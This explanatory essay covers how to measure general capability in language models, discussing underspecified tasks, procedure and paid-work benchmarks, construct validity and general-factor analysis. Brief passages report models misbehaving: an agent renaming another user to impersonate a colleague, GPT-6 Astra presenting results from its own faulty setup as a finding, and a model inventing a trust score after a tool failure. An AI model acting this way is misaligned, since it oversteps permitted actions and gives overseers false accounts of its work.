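# How to measure general capability in language models beyond executing specified tasks

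## Executing a task and working out what the task is

Language models can write text in response to a request and, with access to files and other software, carry out work on a computer. Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Most benchmarks tell the model exactly what to produce and then check whether it did. Office work is seldom specified so fully. A manager who wants a report may not say which figures to use or who will read it, and whoever takes on the job has to settle those points before starting.

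A model therefore needs two abilities. *Execution ability* is how well it carries out a task once the request contains everything needed. *Task interpretation* is working out which task the user intends, by inferring it, exploring the available material or asking. A claim that a model is generally capable covers both, but most published scores come from tests of execution. This raises three questions: what scores on fully specified tasks show about general capability, how researchers test whether a model notices that a request is incomplete and asks about it, and which test designs can distinguish interpretation from execution.

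### One request in four versions

Suppose a sales manager wants a report for "the team". The manager runs two teams, and the shared folder holds a sales file for each quarter. The request could take any of these forms.

| Version | Wording | What the model has to do | What a score could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | "Open q3_sales.csv. Delete the rows marked 'return'. Add up revenue for each region. Save the totals as a table in report.docx." | Follow each step in order | Accuracy in following instructions |
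| Complete goal | "Write a one-page Word report on third-quarter revenue by region, without returns, from q3_sales.csv, for the northern sales team." | Choose the steps and carry them out | Execution ability, including planning |
| Detail left out | "Write a one-page Word report on revenue by region, without returns, for the team." | Notice the gaps, fill them, then write the report | A mixture of interpretation and execution |
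| No stated goal | "The third-quarter sales figures are in q3_sales.csv. The team meets on Thursday." | Work out what the manager wants, if anything | The same mixture, with more weight on interpretation |

The numbered steps and the complete goal are both *fully specified* tasks, because in each case the model receives the goal, the inputs, the constraints and the criteria for success. They still differ in difficulty, since a model could follow the numbered steps perfectly but be unable to plan them itself.

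A request is *underspecified* when its description and the available context do not settle what the user wants. Suppose a user requests a quarterly report on "the team" without saying which quarter. The quarter is *missing information*, a needed detail that is absent. "The team" is *ambiguous information*, a detail that is present but can reasonably be read in more than one way. If the model reports on the wrong quarter, an evaluator cannot tell from the report alone whether the model overlooked the gap or noticed it and guessed, and even a correct report may be partly due to luck.

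With no stated goal, the model has to work out what the task is. It might find that someone filed a regional summary before every earlier meeting and conclude that the manager expects another. It might also ask the user a *clarifying question*, a request for information or permission that the task depends on.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does much the same with 48 computer tasks. Each task has one fully specified version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. One task is a sales report. Its full version identifies the authoritative data and shows the exact form of the submission. The ambiguous version refers only to "available task sources", and the version with missing context also omits the submission instructions. Another task is to count the lines in a file, and its version with no goal gives only the file's location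 and some restrictions.

Across five models, each running in four different programs, success averaged 76.5% on the fully specified versions, 19.4% with the context missing and 12.5% with the goal missing. The models and the underlying tasks were the same throughout, so inability to do the work cannot explain the fall. The fall does not directly measure poor interpretation either, because nobody answered the models' questions, and a model that stopped to ask what the user wanted counted as failing the task. An ideal assistant that always asked and waited would therefore have scored zero on the versions without a goal.

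### The same words in different settings

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) defines a query as underspecified when the query and its context together do not determine the actions the user intends. The same sentence can therefore be underspecified in one context and clear in another. For example, "the team" is clear in a message that a manager posts to the northern sales team's channel, but ambiguous in a private message from a manager who has two teams.

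People constantly rely on shared background when they ask questions. *Who won the last elections?*, a logic thesis at the University of Amsterdam (Huang, 2025), uses the example "When did we become a unified country?" Two people who share a nationality both understand "we", and leaving it unexplained saves them effort. When Huang put the question to a Llama model, it answered as if "we" meant the United States, although it had no shared background from which to work out the referent.

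Context can also change what counts as a good answer. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) point out that the right reply to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the person has hypertension. They had people and models compare pairs of answers with and without such background about the user. With the background, the judges agreed more often, and in some cases the ranking of two models reversed. Ordinary test sets already contain queries with gaps of this sort, usually unintentionally. In a sample of 3,580 queries from five datasets that developers use to test models, a model-based classification labelled 18.27% incomplete and 1.87% ambiguous.

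Researchers do not agree on the vocabulary. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, reserve "underspecification" for missing information and treat ambiguity as a separate problem, whereas Huang, Li and colleagues place both under the wider term. The distinction matters under either usage. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) argues that ambiguity tends to be noticeable because the competing readings are present in the request, while nothing in the request signals missing information, and a model can fill the gap with an assumed value without saying so. The quarter missing from the sales request fits this description, since nothing in the wording shows that it is absent.

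The argument is weaker for larger omissions. Huang and colleagues estimated how much success would rise if models had received the full task in every run where they asked a question. The estimated gain was 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing but only 6.6 when it was ambiguous, presumably because a missing goal is hard to overlook.

### How professionals write for colleagues and for AI

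People may spell out more for a model if they expect it to miss what they leave unsaid. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind with 16 engineers, researchers and designers who used AI heavily in their work. Each participant imagined managing a new team member and picked a complex project that would take a few months. They then spent 20 minutes describing it for a human colleague and 20 minutes describing it for an AI, in an order that varied between participants, and explained their choices in an interview. Petridis and colleagues told participants that the AI was competent and ran on the best models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5.

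The descriptions averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 for the colleague. Participants mostly gave colleagues a purpose, some possible directions and open questions. All 16 specified the outputs they wanted from the AI, half listed the sources it should consult, and several added rules about when it must stop and report back. The paper's title likens the colleague's description to a compass heading and the AI's to railway tracks. One participant worried that an AI told to "use a database" would install a sophisticated system that was hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simpler.

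Nobody ran any of the descriptions, so the study provides evidence about what people believe of AI systems but little about what the systems would have done. The participants were also few, came from one company and judged models that newer ones have since overtaken. Still, the finding complicates the case against fully specified benchmarks. These participants interpreted the task themselves and gave the AI something close to the complete goal or the numbered steps, which is the situation most benchmarks reproduce. In interviews, however, they said they wanted an AI that would question an unclear request before starting work on it.

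### What a score belongs to

Test makers have good reason to remove gaps in their task instructions. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. In its example, a task requires a script but doesn't say where to save it, while the automatic check looks in one particular place, so a model can fail even if its script works. Removing such gaps makes the score a cleaner measure of execution, but it also removes any chance to observe how the model interprets an unclear task.

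Other programs used in a test can also raise or lower a model's score. A model that acts on a computer runs inside *agent software*, which gives it tools, manages the text it sees and carries out its actions. Papers often call this software a harness or scaffold. Tests that allow the model to ask questions usually add a *simulated user*, a program that answers in place of a person and is in most cases another language model.

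A model's results also vary from one attempt to the next, so researchers often run each task several times. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A stricter measure, *pass^k*, requires all *k* attempts to succeed. If a model succeeds in 75% of its attempts, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.25³) and about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times (0.75³).

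The choice between these measures matters a good deal when a task is underspecified. Suppose a model never notices that "the team" could mean either of two teams, picks one at random and writes a flawless report for it. It is right half the time, but its pass@3 is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. This overstates the model's competence, because the manager receives only one report.

### Whether a test measures what its makers claim

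*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The "construct" is that ability, which no one can observe directly. Kearns (2026) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care more about whether a system can do mathematics than about how it scores on a mathematics benchmark. The score is an indicator of that ability, but other things also affect the score.

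Some benchmark scores also depend on the ability to follow instructions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format. On these benchmarks, a model may reason correctly but lose the mark because it formatted its answer wrongly. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity.

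*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out two checks for tests of people that are now standard in psychology. Tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). Agreement is measured by correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relation and 1 when they rise together along a straight line.

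Their example uses data from 1936 on a test of social intelligence and a test of general mental alertness. Three parts of the social intelligence test correlated with one another at .30, .23 and .31, an average of .28. The same three parts correlated with three parts of the mental alertness test at an average of .36. On average, the social subtests therefore predicted results on the mental alertness subtests slightly better than they predicted one another, so the data did not support social intelligence as a separate ability.

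Campbell and Fiske add that every test combines an ability with a method of measuring it, and that two tests can correlate merely because they share a method. If a test of execution and a test of interpretation use the same agent software and style of task, their scores may correlate for that reason alone.

For language models, researchers compare how different tests rank the same set of models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this with 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Tests of one capability, such as reasoning, often correlated as strongly with tests of another capability as with each other. BBQ-accuracy, which is meant to measure social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like the other bias tests did.

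Researchers disagree about how much separation to require. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) calls for scores on theoretically distinct capabilities to be uncorrelated. That seems too strict for execution and interpretation, since both depend on reading a request well and a better model may improve at both. Campbell and Fiske's weaker requirement is more useful here. If a test of noticing and asking ranks models exactly as an ordinary coding test does, it provides no evidence of a separate ability, even if every task in it looks like a test of interpretation.

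## What tests of step-by-step instructions and entry-level work measure

Organisations write standard operating procedures (SOPs) for work that many people have to do in the same way, such as registering a new patient or labelling a hazardous shipment. A test built on an SOP resembles the numbered steps in the sales example, while tests of paid work are closer to the complete goal. Whether high scores on either kind of test indicate general intelligence, as people often assume, depends on what the test leaves for the model to do.

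### One item from a procedure test

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built at Amazon, has more than 1,800 tasks based on ten procedures. One procedure is for classifying dangerous goods. For each task, the model receives a product, the text of the procedure and descriptions of five tools it can call. It gets a severity score from 1 to 5 from each of four sources: the product's safety data sheet, handling guidelines, transport requirements and disposal guidelines. It then adds the scores and converts the total into a hazard class from A to D. The procedure also includes rules for missing data.

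The tools stand in for a company's real systems and return answers the researchers prepared in advance. If they return 4, 3, 5 and 2, the model has to add the numbers to get 14 and report the class that the procedure assigns to that total. A program then compares the reported class with the correct one.

Nandi and colleagues calculate three measures from the number of tasks (*n*), the number the model marks as complete (*n_c*) and the number it gets right (*n_a*). The completion rate is *n_c*/*n*, the success rate among completed tasks is *n_a*/*n_c*, and the overall success rate is *n_a*/*n*, the product of the first two. On dangerous goods, one version of the agent software completed 68% of tasks and got 87% of those right, for an overall success rate of 59%.

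Averaged over all ten procedures, the version that called tools directly succeeded on 27% of tasks, and a second version that alternated written reasoning with tool calls succeeded on 48%. Both ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, which is now long out of date. On a procedure for inspecting aircraft before flight, the first version succeeded on 1% of tasks and the second on 87%. The model was therefore capable of following the procedure, even though the first version almost always failed.

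The benchmark is presented as a test of handling ambiguity as well as following instructions. The example given of ambiguity is a real patient registration procedure from a Texas clinic, in which two separate steps require staff to verify insurance and neither explains how. But a language model wrote the benchmark's own procedures, and it was instructed to state everything necessary for the task explicitly. Some procedures were then made harder with background detail, outdated alternatives and superfluous tools, and people checked that the logic behind each test case was unambiguous. A model taking the test therefore mostly has to ignore distractions to reach a single correct answer.

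Agents get no credit for asking questions in this set-up. The first version of the agent software replies automatically to any clarification request it classifies as non-critical, so that the run can continue without a person. In the customer service procedure, the agent diagnoses faults from an account number, a description of the problem and internal records, without contacting the customer.

### How much the wording of a procedure contributes

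Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, used a later release of the benchmark, with 14 procedures and 2,163 tasks. They report that newer models had by then reached higher scores in the benchmark's own tests, such as 72.4% for Claude 4 Opus. However, they mainly studied how the model receives the procedure.

In one experiment, DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, carried out 12 procedures in their original wording and in a rewritten version. The rewrite named the exact tool and inputs for each step, gave the threshold for each decision, covered unusual cases, and marked requirements with fixed keywords such as MUST and SHOULD. The success rate was 61% with the original wording and 83% with the rewrite. In early trials, the keywords alone made almost no difference. Appending information about the tools to the original text added less than one percentage point.

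The model and the underlying cases stayed the same, so many of its failures on the original wording probably came from trouble working out what the procedure required. Procedure tests therefore involve a narrow kind of task interpretation, in which the model has to match a loosely worded step to the tool or threshold that the test's makers have already decided is right.

A correct answer also does not prove that the model followed the procedure. One of the procedures, Know Your Business, requires checking a company's registration, licences, tax identity and owners before another company deals with it. Schabert and Peters tested four models and found that each gave between 31% and 49% of its correct answers on this procedure without making any of the prescribed checks. In the original version of the benchmark, the model can only approve the company or refer the case to a person, so it can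 presumably often guess the right verdict from the application.

To exclude such answers, Schabert and Peters count a success as "grounded" only if the model called at least half of the tools it was expected to use. On this measure, the gain from the explicit wording falls from 21.8 to 17.8 percentage points. Half is a lenient threshold, and the measure doesn't account for the order of the calls or whether the model used the results.

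They also gave the model the rewritten procedure one step at a time, showing the next step only after it had reported on the current one. Ungrounded answers fell from between 2.1% and 4.5% of all trials, depending on the model, to 0.2% or 0.3%. The smallest model gained 6.5 percentage points in grounded success, but the three larger ones lost between 2.5 and 4.7 points of ordinary success. Schabert and Peters note that a model given one step at a time can no longer look ahead or check its work against the whole procedure. The more capable models therefore seem to benefit from seeing what the instructions are for, even in a test of following instructions.

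### Assignments from professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on whole assignments. This OpenAI benchmark covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on work typical of their jobs, so the tasks are not entry-level. Each task asks the model to produce a document, spreadsheet or other product, often using reference files. Experts from the same occupation compare the result with a human professional's version without knowing which is which. In October 2025, the best models were approaching the quality of the professionals' work, and scores had been rising roughly linearly over time.

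The requests contain much of the context that an employee would normally have to gather. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this mattered by removing details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and what format the result should have. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did worse on the shortened requests because it struggled to work out the missing context.

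The model could find data by opening the files, but the files may contain no sign of other missing details, such as the format a client prefers, and it had nobody to ask. The experiment shows that the full prompt contributed to the score, but not whether GPT-5 noticed the gaps, a limitation it shares with *AM-Bench*. Other researchers have since made GDPval tasks deliberately ambiguous to examine this more directly.

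*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the model colleagues it can ask questions. The benchmark simulates a small software company in which the model browses internal websites, writes code, runs programs and communicates with these colleagues. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a later benchmark built on the same simulated company, language models play the other employees, and the company has working systems for managing projects, storing code, sharing files and chatting, all filled with data.

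Each task has several checkpoints, and a script awards partial credit for those the model reaches. Half of the partial score depends on the share of checkpoint points earned, and the model gets the other half only if it completes the whole task. A model that earns three of four points scores 0.5 × 3/4, or 37.5%, rather than 75%. The best agent that Xu and colleagues tested completed 30% of tasks by itself, but that result is too old to be a good guide to current models.

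This test is broader than one that supplies everything in the request, because the model must get some information from simulated colleagues. In one run, the model could not find the person it needed to question on the chat system, so it changed another user's name to that person's name. It had identified whom to ask but failed to get the information by any reasonable means. However, the task's design determined in advance what information the colleague had and why it mattered. Success is therefore evidence that a model can get information it has reason to seek, and weaker evidence that it would notice an unexpected gap.

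### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from freelance work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the benchmark contains 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The projects include architecture, animation, audio production, data analysis and web applications. In one that Import AI (2026) describes, the model has to re-create a client's engagement ring, which has an emerald-cut centre stone. The benchmark excludes work that depends on talking with the client, such as tutoring, and work that requires a team.

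Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work and judge whether a paying client would accept the AI's work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the main score, the automation rate, as the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best rate was 2.5% when the benchmark appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%.

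These scores, compared with those on GDPval, suggest that the two benchmarks don't measure a single ability to do paid work. Both came out in the same month and compare models with professionals, yet the best models came close to the professionals on GDPval and failed almost every freelance project. The benchmarks have different grading rules, but the choice of tasks probably explains more of the gap. Many of the freelance projects require 3D models, video or sound, and a language model that can write a competent report about a ring may not be able to design one.

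Researchers also disagree about which tasks belong in such a sample. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, consider it a mistake to choose occupations by their share of GDP. They argue that AI's economic impact is very uneven, and that a benchmark for the most advanced models should concentrate on the work where those models will matter most. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and they deliberately excluded government and real estate. This selection is a sensible way to measure the commercial value of frontier models, but it weakens claims about generality because it leaves out ordinary work in which a model might fail.

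### Epoch AI's test of its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model received roughly the context a new employee would have, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

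In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements in a rubric. The rubric lists what Epoch would require of an employee's work, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The researchers warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, partly because the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

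GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. It had carried out the requested experiment but had not checked whether the results meant what they appeared to mean. In a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to learn from but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

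A second round followed in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stayed with their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

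There were no passes, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Before publishing the October results, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If tasks are removed once models can do them, models will tend to fail the ones that remain. The sample is also small and comes from a single employer.

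Still, models had to work out more for themselves in this test than in any of the others. They had to find the relevant material, infer a house style and decide which results were worth reporting. Unlike a new employee in their first week, they could not ask a colleague what a good chart looks like before making one.

### From paid work to general intelligence

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, gave the classic argument for judging machines by their work. In 2005 he proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". A program passes if it can perform the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress towards human-level AI. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the proposal.

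Nilsson's proposal to test machines on human jobs uses the standards employers already have for acceptable work, so nobody has to agree on a definition of intelligence before measuring it. The jobs also vary widely. Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that could learn, and that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, but someone could also pass the test by building a separate program for each job, without creating anything intelligent.

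This argument depends mostly on the range of jobs a model can do. Nilsson started from the claim that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things people can do. Inferring intelligence from job performance also requires assuming that only general intelligence could produce success across so wide a range. That assumption becomes more plausible as a single model succeeds at more kinds of work, because it would be a strange coincidence if the model had separate shortcuts for accounting, engineering, law and nursing.

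Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, applies similar reasoning to a current model, Fable 5.2. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as being "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" done with a computer, and concludes that the model is "almost" there. He calls it "jagged" because it still falls well behind people in some parts of many tasks. He acknowledges that his definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

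That concession shows a difference between Nilsson's test and the benchmarks. He wrote about jobs, whereas the benchmarks contain tasks taken from jobs. Over a year, a sales analyst decides which reports are worth writing, learns what the northern team ignores and finds out that one regional office records its sales late. A benchmark task from the same job starts after most of this has happened. A model could therefore do very well on GDPval and still be far from passing the employment test.

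François Chollet distinguishes skill at particular tasks from intelligence, which he defines as efficiency in acquiring new skills. This raises a further doubt, because a model could succeed at many kinds of tasks through broad training rather than intelligence in this sense.

### The work done before the test begins

Critics of inferring general capability from performance on paid work can point out how many decisions a task's author makes before the model sees the task. Someone has to recognise that a problem exists, decide that it is worth solving, pick out the relevant material and define an acceptable result. These decisions often require more understanding than the work that follows. The tests differ in how many of them they leave to the model.

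| Test | Settled in advance | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| SOP-Bench | The procedure, the tools and the correct answer | Matching steps to tools and applying the rules |
| GDPval | The assignment, the reference files and the expert's version | Planning the work, doing it and presenting the result |
| TheAgentCompany | The assignment, the company's data and the checkpoints | Finding material and getting information from colleagues |
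| Remote Labor Index | The client's brief and the standard of acceptable work | Planning, production and matters of taste |
| Epoch AI's test | The assignment, the background material and the rubric | Finding what is relevant and judging what the results mean |

The objection is strongest against SOP-Bench and weakest against Epoch's test, although Epoch's researchers also chose the assignments. It applies to good scores, which cannot be evidence of abilities the task never required. If a model fails in execution, such as by producing an unusable ring design from a full brief, the failure counts against a claim of general capability no matter who chose the problem.

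Even on tasks of this kind, comparing versions can reveal something about interpretation. DeepSeek V3.2's rise from 61% to 83% and GPT-5's fall on shorter prompts both show that the person who wrote the request contributed to the model's success. A published score from one version counts that person's contribution as the model's.

### When the instruction is wrong

The objection about the task's author assumes that the instructions are correct, but in real work they are sometimes wrong, and a good employee says so. Suppose the manager's numbered steps tell the analyst to delete every row marked "return", but the sales office also uses that label for exchanges, in which the customer swapped an item for another of equal value. Following the step would remove real revenue from the report. An analyst who noticed this would stop and ask, but a test that compares the totals with an answer key based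 on the written steps would mark the analyst wrong.

A flaw in SOP-Bench produced something close to this case. In one procedure, the model inspects warehouse packages, and an early step uses a tool to check whether a barcode matches the order. Schabert and Peters found that, because of a programming error, the tool based its result on whether the order number was odd or even. A model that followed the procedure correctly would reach the wrong answer in 41% of cases. They excluded the procedure from their main experiments. They discovered the error from the records that models left after each step, and they say an ordinary run with only a final answer would not have revealed it.

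This case shows that a model can score low because it followed its instructions. Nobody designed it as a test of judgement, and it would make a poor one, because a model could hardly see inside the tool. To test judgement deliberately, an evaluator might plant a fault that leaves visible signs and give credit to a model that reports it.

One failure in the older SOP-Bench results is easier to blame on the model. The procedure for moderating online content uses a tool to calculate how far the platform should trust a user. When the tool failed, the model sometimes invented a score between 0 and 100 and carried on, whereas a conscientious employee would have reported that the system was down. If the model's final answer happened to be correct, the overall success rate would still have counted it as a success.

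But organisations do not always want workers to exercise this kind of judgement. Schabert and Peters point to research on human workplaces where strict checklists made work more consistent but left workers less able to catch errors in the checklist. A company classifying dangerous goods may reasonably accept that drawback, since an auditor has to be able to reconstruct every decision. How an intelligent worker responds to a bad instruction therefore depends partly on their authority. They can nearly always raise a concern, but they often aren't permitted to quietly depart from the procedure. The tests discussed here rarely distinguish between these two responses.

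### What follows from a high score

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that people also work on problems specified by others. Call centre staff follow scripts, freelancers receive briefs and junior analysts write the reports their managers request. Nobody concludes that these people lack general intelligence because they did not choose the assignment. If a model does the same work equally well, denying it the same credit looks like a double standard.

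The reply answers one version of the objection. Specified work is real work, some of it is difficult, and the ability to do it well has considerable economic value, so it would be unreasonable to dismiss the Remote Labor Index just because clients wrote the briefs.

The argument is weaker as a defence of inferring general intelligence from these tests. An analyst who can complete a specified report can almost certainly also notice that the folder is empty, remember last week's complaint and ask which team the manager means. The report gives an employer good evidence of these other abilities because they usually occur together in people. It is uncertain whether they occur together in a model, and GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment suggests that they don't always. The model was capable enough to run an experiment on other AI systems but overlooked a fault in the set-up that an attentive assistant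 might have caught.

Treating a model and a junior analyst equally would require giving the model the whole job, including the chance to ask questions. The analyst's manager expects questions, and would be annoyed to receive a finished report about the wrong team. A benchmark that allows one attempt and no contact with anyone leaves out this part of the job for people and models alike.

A model's score on these tests indicates what share of similar tasks it can complete to the graders' standard with similar agent software. If the sample of tasks is broad, the score is evidence of general execution ability, but it does not establish general intelligence. Results can depend heavily on the sample, as the gap between GDPval and Remote Labor Index scores in October 2025 shows, so a score on one should not be used in place of a score on the other.

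Only repeated attempts at the same tasks can show whether a model is reliable. Schabert and Peters ran each task once for each model and method, and Epoch gave models one attempt. An 80% success rate from single attempts could mean that a model always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks, or that it has an 80% chance of succeeding on each task. Its pass^3, the rate at which it succeeds in all of three attempts at a task, would be 80% in the first case and about 51% in the second. An employer deciding whether to stop checking the work would need to know which case applies.

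## Whether scores on many benchmarks show one general ability

A model's result on one benchmark is weak evidence about how it will do at a different kind of work. However, models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago and still disagree about what it means. If a single ability explains this pattern in models, their results on fully specified tasks could also be evidence of how they handle unclear requests.

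### How to calculate a general factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests are positively correlated. Someone with strong verbal skills, for example, is more likely than average to have a good memory and to do well at spatial puzzles. Spearman proposed that a single underlying variable, general intelligence or *g*, explains these correlations.

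A *general factor* is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. One common way to calculate it starts from a table with a row for each person or model and a column for each test:

1. Standardise each column by subtracting the test's average score and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every test has a variance of 1.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests and arrange the results in a square matrix.
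3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from one model to another. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always produce more variation.

The variance of this weighted sum equals the largest *eigenvalue* of the matrix. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the total variance equals the number of tests. The component's share of the total variance is therefore the eigenvalue divided by the number of tests.

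Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied principal component analysis to language models' scores on five benchmarks. The largest eigenvalue was 4.50 out of a total of 5, so the first component accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with 20% if the benchmarks had been uncorrelated. Five benchmarks that all correlated with one another at 0.875 would give the same eigenvalue (1 + 4 × 0.875 = 4.50). The five weights were between 0.44 and 0.46, so a model's score on the component is nearly proportional to its average standardised score.

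Some studies use factor analysis instead of principal component analysis. Factor analysis separates the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each test, so its percentages of explained variance are not directly comparable with those from principal component analysis.

### General factors in language models

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Fewer than half of the possible scores were available. Only 19 models had results on all five benchmarks used to calculate the 90% figure, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. Krakauer then repeated the calculation without the science benchmark for each of four periods.

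| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all improved their models the same way, by training larger ones on more data, and later began to specialise. But the last figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to test whether a second factor is real. Leading models were probably also close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks by then, and a test on which all models score nearly the same adds little but noise to a correlation. With the science benchmark included, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods. This is somewhat better evidence of a decline, though each figure comes from only seven models.

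*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed a much larger sample. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models listed on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Scores on the 12 tests all correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. In people, the correlations are usually 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

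Nine of the 12 tests used questions from a single benchmark, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. Campbell and Fiske's warning that tests can correlate because they share a method applies here, and Ilić and Gignac accept that the narrow selection may have made the general factor look stronger.

Ilić and Gignac call the factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence. Gignac had argued earlier that language models may show *achievement*, meaning learned expertise, because an intelligence test needs problems that are new to the test-taker. Krakauer presents achievement as the conclusion of the 2024 study, but Ilić and Gignac say only that the question remains open.

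*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined more recent models, using a July 2026 leaderboard with 12 benchmarks, four of which represent paid or multi-step work, including GDPval. All 12 scores were available for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Zhu also compared the eigenvalues with those from random data of the same size, a standard check on how many factors to keep. Only the first eigenvalue exceeded its threshold (9.53 against 1.79), as the second was 0.91 against 1.57. The general factor was therefore still strong well after Krakauer's last period began, although the two studies used different models and tests.

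### Placing models and benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI uses these correlations to calculate its Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The index solves a practical problem. Benchmarks soon become too easy for new models, and evaluators stop using them, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no tests in common. Schools face the same difficulty when students sit different exams, and Ho and colleagues adapted a solution from educational testing called item response theory. Their formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark is:

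score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A program chooses all the values together so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This method can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were run on. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

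Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range. The units are arbitrary because Epoch AI set the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful.

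The index can predict some results that were not used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues tested it on *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. They used about 60% of the models to fit a relation between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation. Individual benchmarks accounted for less, with a median of 62% among the 18 with enough data.

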